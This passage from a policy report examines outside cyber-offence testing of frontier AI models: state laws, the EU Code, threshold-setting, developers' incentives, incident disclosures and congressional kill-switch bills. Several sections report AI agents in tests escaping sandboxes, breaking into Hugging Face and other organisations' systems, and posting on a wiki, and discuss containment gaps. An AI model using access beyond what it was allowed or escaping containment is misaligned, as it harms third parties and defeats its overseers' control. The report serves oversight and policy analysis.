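Illinois's SB 315 goes further. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) reports that frontier developers that made more than $500 million in revenue the previous year must hire an independent auditor every year. Some of the law's duties begin on 1 January 2027, but the framework and audit duties begin a year later.

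The auditors will examine whether a company follows its own framework, whether its internal controls work, and whether there are material gaps, according to MS Law Group's *Illinois Takes Aim at Frontier AI*. The company must publish a summary of the audit.

A company's risk from setting a vague threshold may depend largely on how auditors and courts interpret "material gaps". If the term covers only failures to follow the framework, that risk is small. If it also covers gaps in the framework itself, an auditor could report that the company had never defined "significant uplift", but could not replace the phrase with a number.

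An Illinois audit also differs from a cyber evaluation. An auditor might confirm that a company ran every test in its framework without giving the model any hacking tasks of their own. An auditor who did this would find skipped tests but not flaws in how the tests were designed.

### Models used only inside the company

A model can be dangerous before its developer releases it. Maheshwari, O'Brien and colleagues note in *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* that Anthropic used Claude Mythos Preview internally for at least six weeks before announcing it. OpenAI never intended to release the prototype responsible for most of the trouble at Hugging Face.

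California, New York and the European Code all require developers to plan for the risks of internal use and to report on their safeguards and the remaining risks, according to Maheshwari and colleagues. California's law requires a large developer to send the Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use (California Legislature, *Artificial intelligence models*). Illinois will require regular summaries too (Illinois Senate Republicans, *New law establishes AI safety and transparency standards*, 2026).

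These reports mostly go to officials and contain the company's own account. Maheshwari and colleagues propose a common format that would satisfy all three sets of rules. They also want a new report whenever a company starts using a substantially more capable or riskier model internally. These changes would help officials compare companies, but would not give them an independent test result.

The European Code requires signatories to manage risk throughout a model's life, including when only the company uses it. But it requires the full assessment, with outside evaluators, only before release, not before internal use. During development, a company can rely on lighter tests unless their results, or an incident, make further testing necessary. A model that is never released might therefore never be assessed by an outside evaluator.

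### Technical guidance on testing and containment

Governments and industry bodies have published much advice on how to run the tests, but most of it is voluntary. NIST's draft guidance and AISI's testing software help evaluators measure what a model can do, while ISO/IEC 42001, the international standard for managing AI within an organisation, covers the organisation's procedures. None of the three sets a limit on how capable a model may be at hacking.

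By February 2026, the members of the Frontier Model Forum had not agreed on what counts as "significant" uplift. The Forum also raises the harder question of how to count small amounts of help to many people. A model that helped 10,000 beginners slightly might do more damage than one that helped a single expert a great deal, and a threshold based on one typical attacker could miss this.

The main Chinese framework comes from a research laboratory and has no legal force. In *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) apply it at the Shanghai AI Laboratory to 13 Chinese and American models. They separate uplift from autonomy, as Western companies do. They test uplift with capture-the-flag challenges from Cybench and autonomy with 32 simulated environments, 17 of them new.

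The uplift test does not measure uplift directly because it has no human users. The researchers also found that models consistently failed tasks that needed long planning, but they tested models available by the end of January. Claude Mythos Preview later completed every Cybench task, so that result is out of date.

Britain has a voluntary code on securing AI systems. In its early 2025 *Government response on cyber security for AI*, DSIT promised binding requirements for the few companies that develop the most powerful models, but AISI still relies on voluntary agreements for access to models.

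As of September, the American government had still not published its threshold for a "covered frontier model", so developers and auditors could not check a model against it.

Containment rules are also incomplete. The European Code calls for sandboxes around models, such as virtual machines, to stop a model from copying its own weights out. It does not specifically require testers to cut off internet access, watch the test live, or give someone the authority to stop it. A test environment could therefore protect the weights well and still let a model attack outside systems.

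The Code is much more precise about theft than about containment. Signatories must plan to protect their models from attacks by groups roughly equivalent to ten experienced professionals, spending several months and up to €1 million. A similarly precise containment rule could specify which abilities the tested model is assumed to have and how many independent barriers it would have to defeat.

The American practices for preventing and handling test failures, published in October, come closer to what testers need, but they are voluntary. California's law could give such advice some force because it requires a company's framework to explain how the company incorporates national and international standards. If a large developer promised in its framework to follow the October practices, the state could fine it for ignoring them, although the threat of a fine also discourages specific promises.

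### Calculating a threshold with Bayesian networks

Jackson and colleagues want thresholds to mark the point at which a risk becomes intolerable, and to combine test results with evidence about real attacks, defences and harm. They propose Bayesian networks, which could replace words such as "significant" with numbers.

The worked example is phishing. It covers how AI makes messages more convincing, targets victims better, automates the infrastructure behind attacks and increases their volume, as well as how AI helps defenders.

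A much simpler version, with invented numbers, shows how this could work. Suppose a regulator decides that a model is too dangerous if 10,000 of its phishing messages would deceive more than 150 people. Email filters let 20 per cent of the messages through, so 2,000 people see one. A model that is excellent at deception fools 12 per cent of those people, and a mediocre one fools 4 per cent.

Before testing, the developer thinks there is a 40 per cent chance that the model is excellent. The expected number of victims is 2,000 × (0.4 × 0.12 + 0.6 × 0.04) = 144, just below the threshold.

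The model then passes a test that excellent models pass 90 per cent of the time and mediocre ones 30 per cent. The chance that it is excellent rises to 0.36 / (0.36 + 0.18), or about 67 per cent. The expected number of victims rises to about 187, so the model crosses the threshold.

If the developer then argues that filters let only 15 per cent of messages through, the estimate falls to 140 and the same model is acceptable again. That might be a fair correction or a convenient choice, but an outside auditor could see that this one figure had changed the verdict.

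The method is probably better suited to phishing than to the attacks that worry developers most. Phishing happens constantly, so researchers can collect plenty of data on it. They have far less evidence about how often a beginner with a powerful model would try to disable a power grid.

Jackson and colleagues do not propose a definitive threshold, and someone would still have to decide that 150 victims is the limit. But because that is a decision about how much harm is acceptable, a government is better placed to make it than a company that wants to sell the model.

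### Which rules reach each job

The table returns to the three jobs that the word "audit" covers: setting the threshold, running the test and checking the developer's claim.

| Rule or guidance | Status in December 2026 | Threshold | Test | Check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | In force; enforceable since August | The developer sets measurable tiers | General quality rules; outside testing before release, with two exceptions | The AI Office receives the results and can evaluate models |
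| California's SB 53 | In force | The developer sets its own | No specific cyber test | No required outside audit |
| New York's RAISE Act | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 | The developer sets its own | No specific cyber test | No required outside audit |
| Illinois's SB 315 | Begins on 1 January 2027; framework and audit duties a year later | The developer sets its own | No specific cyber test | Annual audit, mainly against the developer's own framework |
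| US executive order | Voluntary for developers | Set by the government but unpublished | Classified government test | Government agencies |
| NIST, AISI and Frontier Model Forum guidance | Voluntary; NIST's uplift guidance is a draft | No common limit on uplift | Advice on methods, and shared software | No duty to admit an auditor |
| Shanghai AI Laboratory's framework | Voluntary | No legal limit | Cyber challenges and simulated attacks | No legal duty |

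## What would lead developers to accept outside testing

Outside Europe, developers mostly decide for themselves whether anyone else tests their models for cyber-offence. A company that expects to lose more than it gains from outside testing will probably refuse the test or limit what the tester can see.

### What a developer can gain

The most concrete benefit of outside testing for developers is early warning. Meta learned from Irregular that one of its models had exploited a flaw in another organisation's service during a test, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Meta Joins OpenAI and Anthropic in Reporting AI Exploit Incident*. Anthropic found its fourth incident while preparing transcripts for METR. The Meta incident only partly supports the case for outside testing, though, because Irregular had caused the problem by leaving the internet connection open.

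Openness can also improve a company's reputation. *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* reports that Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, credited OpenAI for its cooperation after the July break-in, and observes that the incident also advertised OpenAI's models. A developer may therefore welcome an outside test that shows its model can break into a browser much more than one that shows its staff ignored an alert.

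Customers could refuse to buy an untested model, and insurers could charge its developer more. There is little public evidence that either has happened for cyber-offence. Many victims of an AI-assisted attack would be neither the developer's customers nor its insurers, so both groups have less reason to insist on testing than the card companies, which lose money to fraud.

Governments could make outside testing a condition of their contracts. But the Pentagon suspended its certification scheme for contractors partly because it feared losing innovative suppliers, and it might also fear losing the few companies that build frontier models.

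An outside test might also protect a developer in court, because in a negligence case the developer could cite a good report as evidence that it had taken reasonable care. The report would be less useful under strict liability, where a company pays for the harm it causes however careful it was. Paul Ohm, a Georgetown law professor, asked senators to consider strict liability for cases where an AI agent physically injures or kills someone or damages critical infrastructure (Liu, 2026, *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack*). That would still give developers a reason to pay for tests, because preventing the harm would be the surest way to avoid liability.

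### What it can lose

Delay probably worries developers most. Kokotajlo (2026), in *Senate Testimony Sept 2026*, describes Anthropic and OpenAI as racing each other towards superintelligence. He left OpenAI partly because he had lost confidence in it, so he is hardly neutral, but few people would dispute that the two companies compete fiercely.

It is hard to find a release that an outside cyber test has clearly delayed, because evaluators have usually had to fit into the developer's schedule. Developers are more likely to curtail outside testing than to delay a release for it. After its incidents, Anthropic paused external cyber evaluations of its unreleased models but paused internal ones only briefly.

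Competition can make an otherwise worthwhile test unprofitable. Suppose, using invented numbers, that an outside test would cost a company $1 million and save it $20 million on average by catching serious faults, a net gain of $19 million. If the delay also let a rival release first and that lost the company $40 million, testing would leave it $21 million worse off. A rule that made both companies wait would remove most of that $40 million loss.

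American law cannot make a Chinese company wait, and this came up repeatedly at the Senate hearing on 30 September. Senator Joni Ernst said that "if we pause, we're not going to see China pause". Senator Ruben Gallego doubted that the Chinese government, which restricts the internet so severely, would let AI agents operate unchecked. Ernst's argument is stronger against a long pause than against a few weeks of outside testing, some of which could happen during the developer's own testing.

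The direct cost of a basic audit, perhaps a few hundred thousand dollars, is unlikely to deter a large developer. Leaks are a more serious concern, as the theft of METR's key showed.

Developers also have reason to fear that investigators and opponents will use an evaluator's findings against them. METR published its report on the Hugging Face incident on 26 August. Two weeks later, the Office of Senator Blumenthal (2026) demanded answers from OpenAI in a letter that cited the report. Senator Josh Hawley began his own inquiry and called OpenAI's handling of the test "reckless", according to Axios' *OpenAI faces Senate probe into Hugging Face breach* (2026).

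On 29 September, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology sued OpenAI under California's computer-access law. The group wants an order barring OpenAI and its agents from entering other people's systems without permission. It is not seeking damages. OpenAI says the case is "completely without merit", Liu reports.

Both senators also criticised OpenAI for what it had held back. Blumenthal objected to the limits on METR's investigation, and Hawley to the redactions in OpenAI's own report. A follow-up letter from the Office of Congressman Casar complained that OpenAI had not released the logs he had asked for. A cautious lawyer might still conclude that OpenAI should have let METR see less, because secrecy may help a company in court, but it did not protect OpenAI from criticism in Congress.

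### How one disclosure led to others

The disclosures of July and August 2026 are the best available evidence on whether developers will volunteer bad news.

| Date | Who went public | How they had learned of the problem | Had an outsider already gone public? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 July | Hugging Face | Its own monitoring | No |
| 21 July | OpenAI | It compared evidence with Hugging Face | Yes, though Hugging Face did not yet know who was responsible |
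| 30 July | Anthropic | It searched its records after OpenAI's announcement | No |
| 4 August | AISI | Its security team noticed unusual data leaving a test system | No |
| 4 August | OpenAI, about further incidents | Two outside testing partners found them | AISI published its own account that day |
| 5 or 6 August | Meta | Irregular told it | Unclear |

Meta's entry is unclear because accounts differ. A letter published by the Office of Senator Blunt Rochester (2026) dates Meta's disclosure to 5 August. Fortune (2026) credits the news site The Information with first reporting the incident on 6 August, the day after Meta launched a coding agent. If Fortune is right, Meta may only have confirmed what a journalist had already found.

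OpenAI's announcement of 21 July is little evidence of its willingness to volunteer bad news. Hugging Face had already announced the break-in and reported it to the police, so OpenAI could hardly have stayed silent for long once the two companies had compared evidence. OpenAI had not told the public about the internet access its staff had seen in May.

Anthropic's case is more encouraging because it published its findings when it could have just warned the affected organisations privately. The two it reached had not noticed anything, according to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing*. However, Anthropic says it began its search in response to OpenAI's disclosure, which followed Hugging Face's. If Hugging Face had not noticed and announced the intrusion, Anthropic might not have looked until much later.

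AISI's disclosure depended least on Hugging Face's, because AISI's own monitoring caught the problem. AISI published within a week. It might have been slower, or said less, if two companies had not just made similar admissions, but as a public body with no product to sell, it had less commercial reason to hold back.

Without Hugging Face, voluntary openness would probably have come later and from fewer organisations. Events in September support this. Outside researchers found nearly 20,000 posts that OpenAI's agents had left on an old German-language wiki, and OpenAI then confirmed the incident. Moody (2026) writes that OpenAI seems to have known about it for many months. In questions to the company, reproduced by Capitol Releases, Blumenthal cites an unnamed OpenAI employee, quoted in Time magazine, as saying that "related incidents have been happening for a while". This single anonymous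 remark is weak evidence, but it is consistent with the warnings OpenAI has admitted receiving.

Anthropic said nothing about its incidents before July because it did not know about them. OpenAI was also silent, but it knew about some of its own. A duty to report incidents would have covered the ones OpenAI knew about, if the law defined an incident broadly enough. Only a duty to search old test records would have helped with Anthropic's.

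Developers that search their records for incidents currently risk political scrutiny. Senators wrote to Meta within days of its disclosure. Alabama opened an investigation after the incidents at OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, according to OECD's *Autonomous AI Models Escape Testing, Attack Hugging Face, Prompting US Investigation* (2026), an AI-written summary. A company that had never checked its records would have had nothing to disclose and received no letter. Lawmakers could make searching less risky by setting lower penalties for incidents that a company finds and reports itself, and higher ones for failing to look.

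OpenAI has proposed a voluntary alternative. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reports that in September the company identified six more incidents and published a framework for reporting such cases, with outside auditors for the more complex ones. Henry Papadatos, who runs SaferAI, welcomed the companies' transparency but told Axios that it depended only on their goodwill, and OpenAI's record before July suggests he is right to want more than that.

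### Who pays the evaluator

An evaluator's funding affects whom it can risk upsetting. A contracted evaluator such as Irregular has a strong reason to give its client bad news in private, since the client is paying for it and will be angry to learn it elsewhere, but much less reason to tell anyone else. Irregular told Meta about the July problem but published its own account only after its clients had spoken publicly. CyberScoop's *Irregular says ‘human oversight’ responsible for AI sandbox escape incidents* notes that the post was unsigned and gave few details about the repairs. Irregular may also have been protecting itself, since its own mistake was part of the story.

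A government institute does not need developers' money, so it can criticise them without losing a contract. AISI has criticised developers and has published its own failures. But ministers can cut its budget or change its priorities. Its much smaller American counterpart had stopped publishing its research by November. A government that wants its own companies to lead the world may also be reluctant to embarrass them.

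Donations allow METR to refuse fees from developers, and it has published conclusions that must have been unwelcome to Anthropic. It still relies on companies for access and free tokens. Its donors may also have preferences about its findings. Curi reports that critics have singled out people at METR for their ties to effective altruism, a movement that has funded much of the work on AI risk. An evaluator whose donors are worried about AI might find it easier to publish alarming results than reassuring ones, which is the opposite of the usual concern about auditors. However, METR has repeatedly agreed with Anthropic that the overall risk from the company's models was low.

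Personal ties can matter as much as money. One of the lead investigators of the Hugging Face incident is married to Paul Christiano, who recently joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation. METR says he joined after the investigation ended. That is a reasonable answer for this investigation, but the tie would be a clear conflict of interest in another one.

A central fund that chose the evaluators, as in the Gujarat experiment, would avoid several of these problems. Developers could pay into it in proportion to their revenue, and no developer could stop paying an evaluator because it disliked a report. Developers would still control access to their models unless a law required them to grant it.

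### What Congress has proposed

Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act on 23 July, two days after OpenAI's disclosure. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), the bill would have the Department of Homeland Security require companies to keep the ability to stop their most powerful systems, and the department could order them to slow or shut down a system. The bill covers systems that cost more than $100 million in computing to train. If the operator offers a system to others, the system must also have earned the operator at least $500 million in the previous year to be covered. Companies would have to report serious incidents within 15 days.

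The bill would probably not have covered the Hugging Face incident, even though incidents of that kind made people want it. It applies to systems offered to third parties and to incidents "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing", whereas OpenAI's agents escaped from a test and included an unreleased model. The gap is understandable, because *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* reports that the draft is dated 13 July, before anyone had announced the break-in. The sponsors could still remove the exemption for testing.

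The FRONTIER Act, from Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, matters more for outside testing. It seems to be the bill that Reuters' *White House monitors OpenAI's 'rogue' AI incident, lawmakers propose 'kill switch'* (2026) describes as requiring independent security audits of the most powerful models by auditors that the Commerce Department accredits. As introduced, the Act would also stop states from adding their own audit and incident-reporting requirements.

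| Proposal | Main idea | Latest known status |
|---|---|---|
| AI Kill Switch Act, House | Federal power to order a shutdown | In the House Homeland Security Committee in late November |
| FRONTIER Act, House | Accredited audits, incident reports and limits on state rules | Trahan outlined changes on 19 November; no revised text by the end of the month |
| Bipartisan draft, Senate | A duty of care for AI companies and power to block unsafe models | Talks at a standstill in late September |
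| AI Emergency Button Act, Senate | A "kill switch" | Blocked in September |

The Senate draft would also override state laws, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026) reports that Ted Cruz, who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, said the two parties had not agreed on a bill and any committee vote would have to wait until after the November election. Senator John Kennedy tried to advance his Emergency Button bill by unanimous consent, which a single objection can prevent, according to *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill* (The Express Tribune, 2026).

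The September hearing produced no bill, but it showed how much Congress depends on outside evaluators for its facts. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, declined to appear, but Chris Painter, METR's president, told the senators that about 700 of the roughly 10,000 agents in OpenAI's test had taken part in compromising Hugging Face. Hawley, who chaired the hearing, argued for liability on the principle that "if you break it, you pay for it". Senator Andy Kim worried that many incidents may never become public.

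The industry has not opposed federal rules outright. OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, Chris Lehane, wrote that the company wanted to work with Congress on national safety regulation, according to Semafor. One national law could suit a large developer, particularly if it replaced stricter state laws, and Congress could offer such a law in return for compulsory audits. But Lieu has said he would reject a bill that stopped states from going further, and Trahan's November outline would let stronger state laws stand. Both positions make the offer less attractive to developers.

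The White House favours letting the industry police itself. An official told Curi that the leading companies "haven't agreed on anything" and needed to reach a consensus on what they wanted. Waiting for that consensus makes little sense, because each company gains if its rivals accept stricter testing than it does. Lieu, who joins the House leadership when Democrats take control in January, is drafting a bill on testing, auditing and disclosure. It would still need the Senate's approval and, unless Congress overrode a veto, the president's.

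### Small fines and large markets

Fines under existing state laws are small relative to developers' revenue, and new federal laws could have the same weakness. A fine of $1 million is 0.2 per cent of annual revenue for a company that earns $500 million, the level at which Illinois's audit duty begins, and the leading developers are far larger.

In the earlier example, the company was $21 million better off skipping the outside test. If it had promised the test in its framework and California fined it $1 million for breaking that promise, it would still be $20 million better off. The Kill Switch Act's ordinary maximum penalty of $2 million a day would exceed the gain on the eleventh day, but that bill does not require outside tests. Its penalty for defying an emergency shutdown order could reach $20 million a day.

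Europe's maximum fine, 3 per cent of turnover, would be $60 million for this company. Skipping the test would be a bad bet if the company put its chance of paying the full amount above about 35 per cent.

Defenders of the existing laws can reply that developers care more about access to markets than about fines. If the company earned a quarter of its revenue in Europe, it would lose about $1.4 million in sales each day regulators kept its model off that market, and a 16-day ban would cancel the gain from skipping the test. A fine is also paid only once, while a ban may keep reducing sales after it ends because customers who switched to a rival may not come back.

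Governments have used this kind of pressure. An article on the website of the Office of Congressman Ted Lieu mentions "recent White House clampdowns" on advanced OpenAI and Anthropic models over possible security risks. In Europe, the EU's cybersecurity agency had access to both companies' strongest models within six weeks of the Commission gaining its power to restrict or recall models. Both companies had to take that power into account, though the timing does not prove that it was the reason for the access.

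The threat has to be believable, however. A regulator may hesitate to withdraw a model that thousands of businesses already depend on, and the companies know this. Keeping a new model off the market until an evaluator has finished is easier, because nobody depends on it yet. Such a rule would also prevent a company from releasing before its rivals by skipping the test. It would apply equally to American and Chinese companies that wanted to sell in that market, but would be harder to enforce against a developer that published its model's weights for anyone to download.
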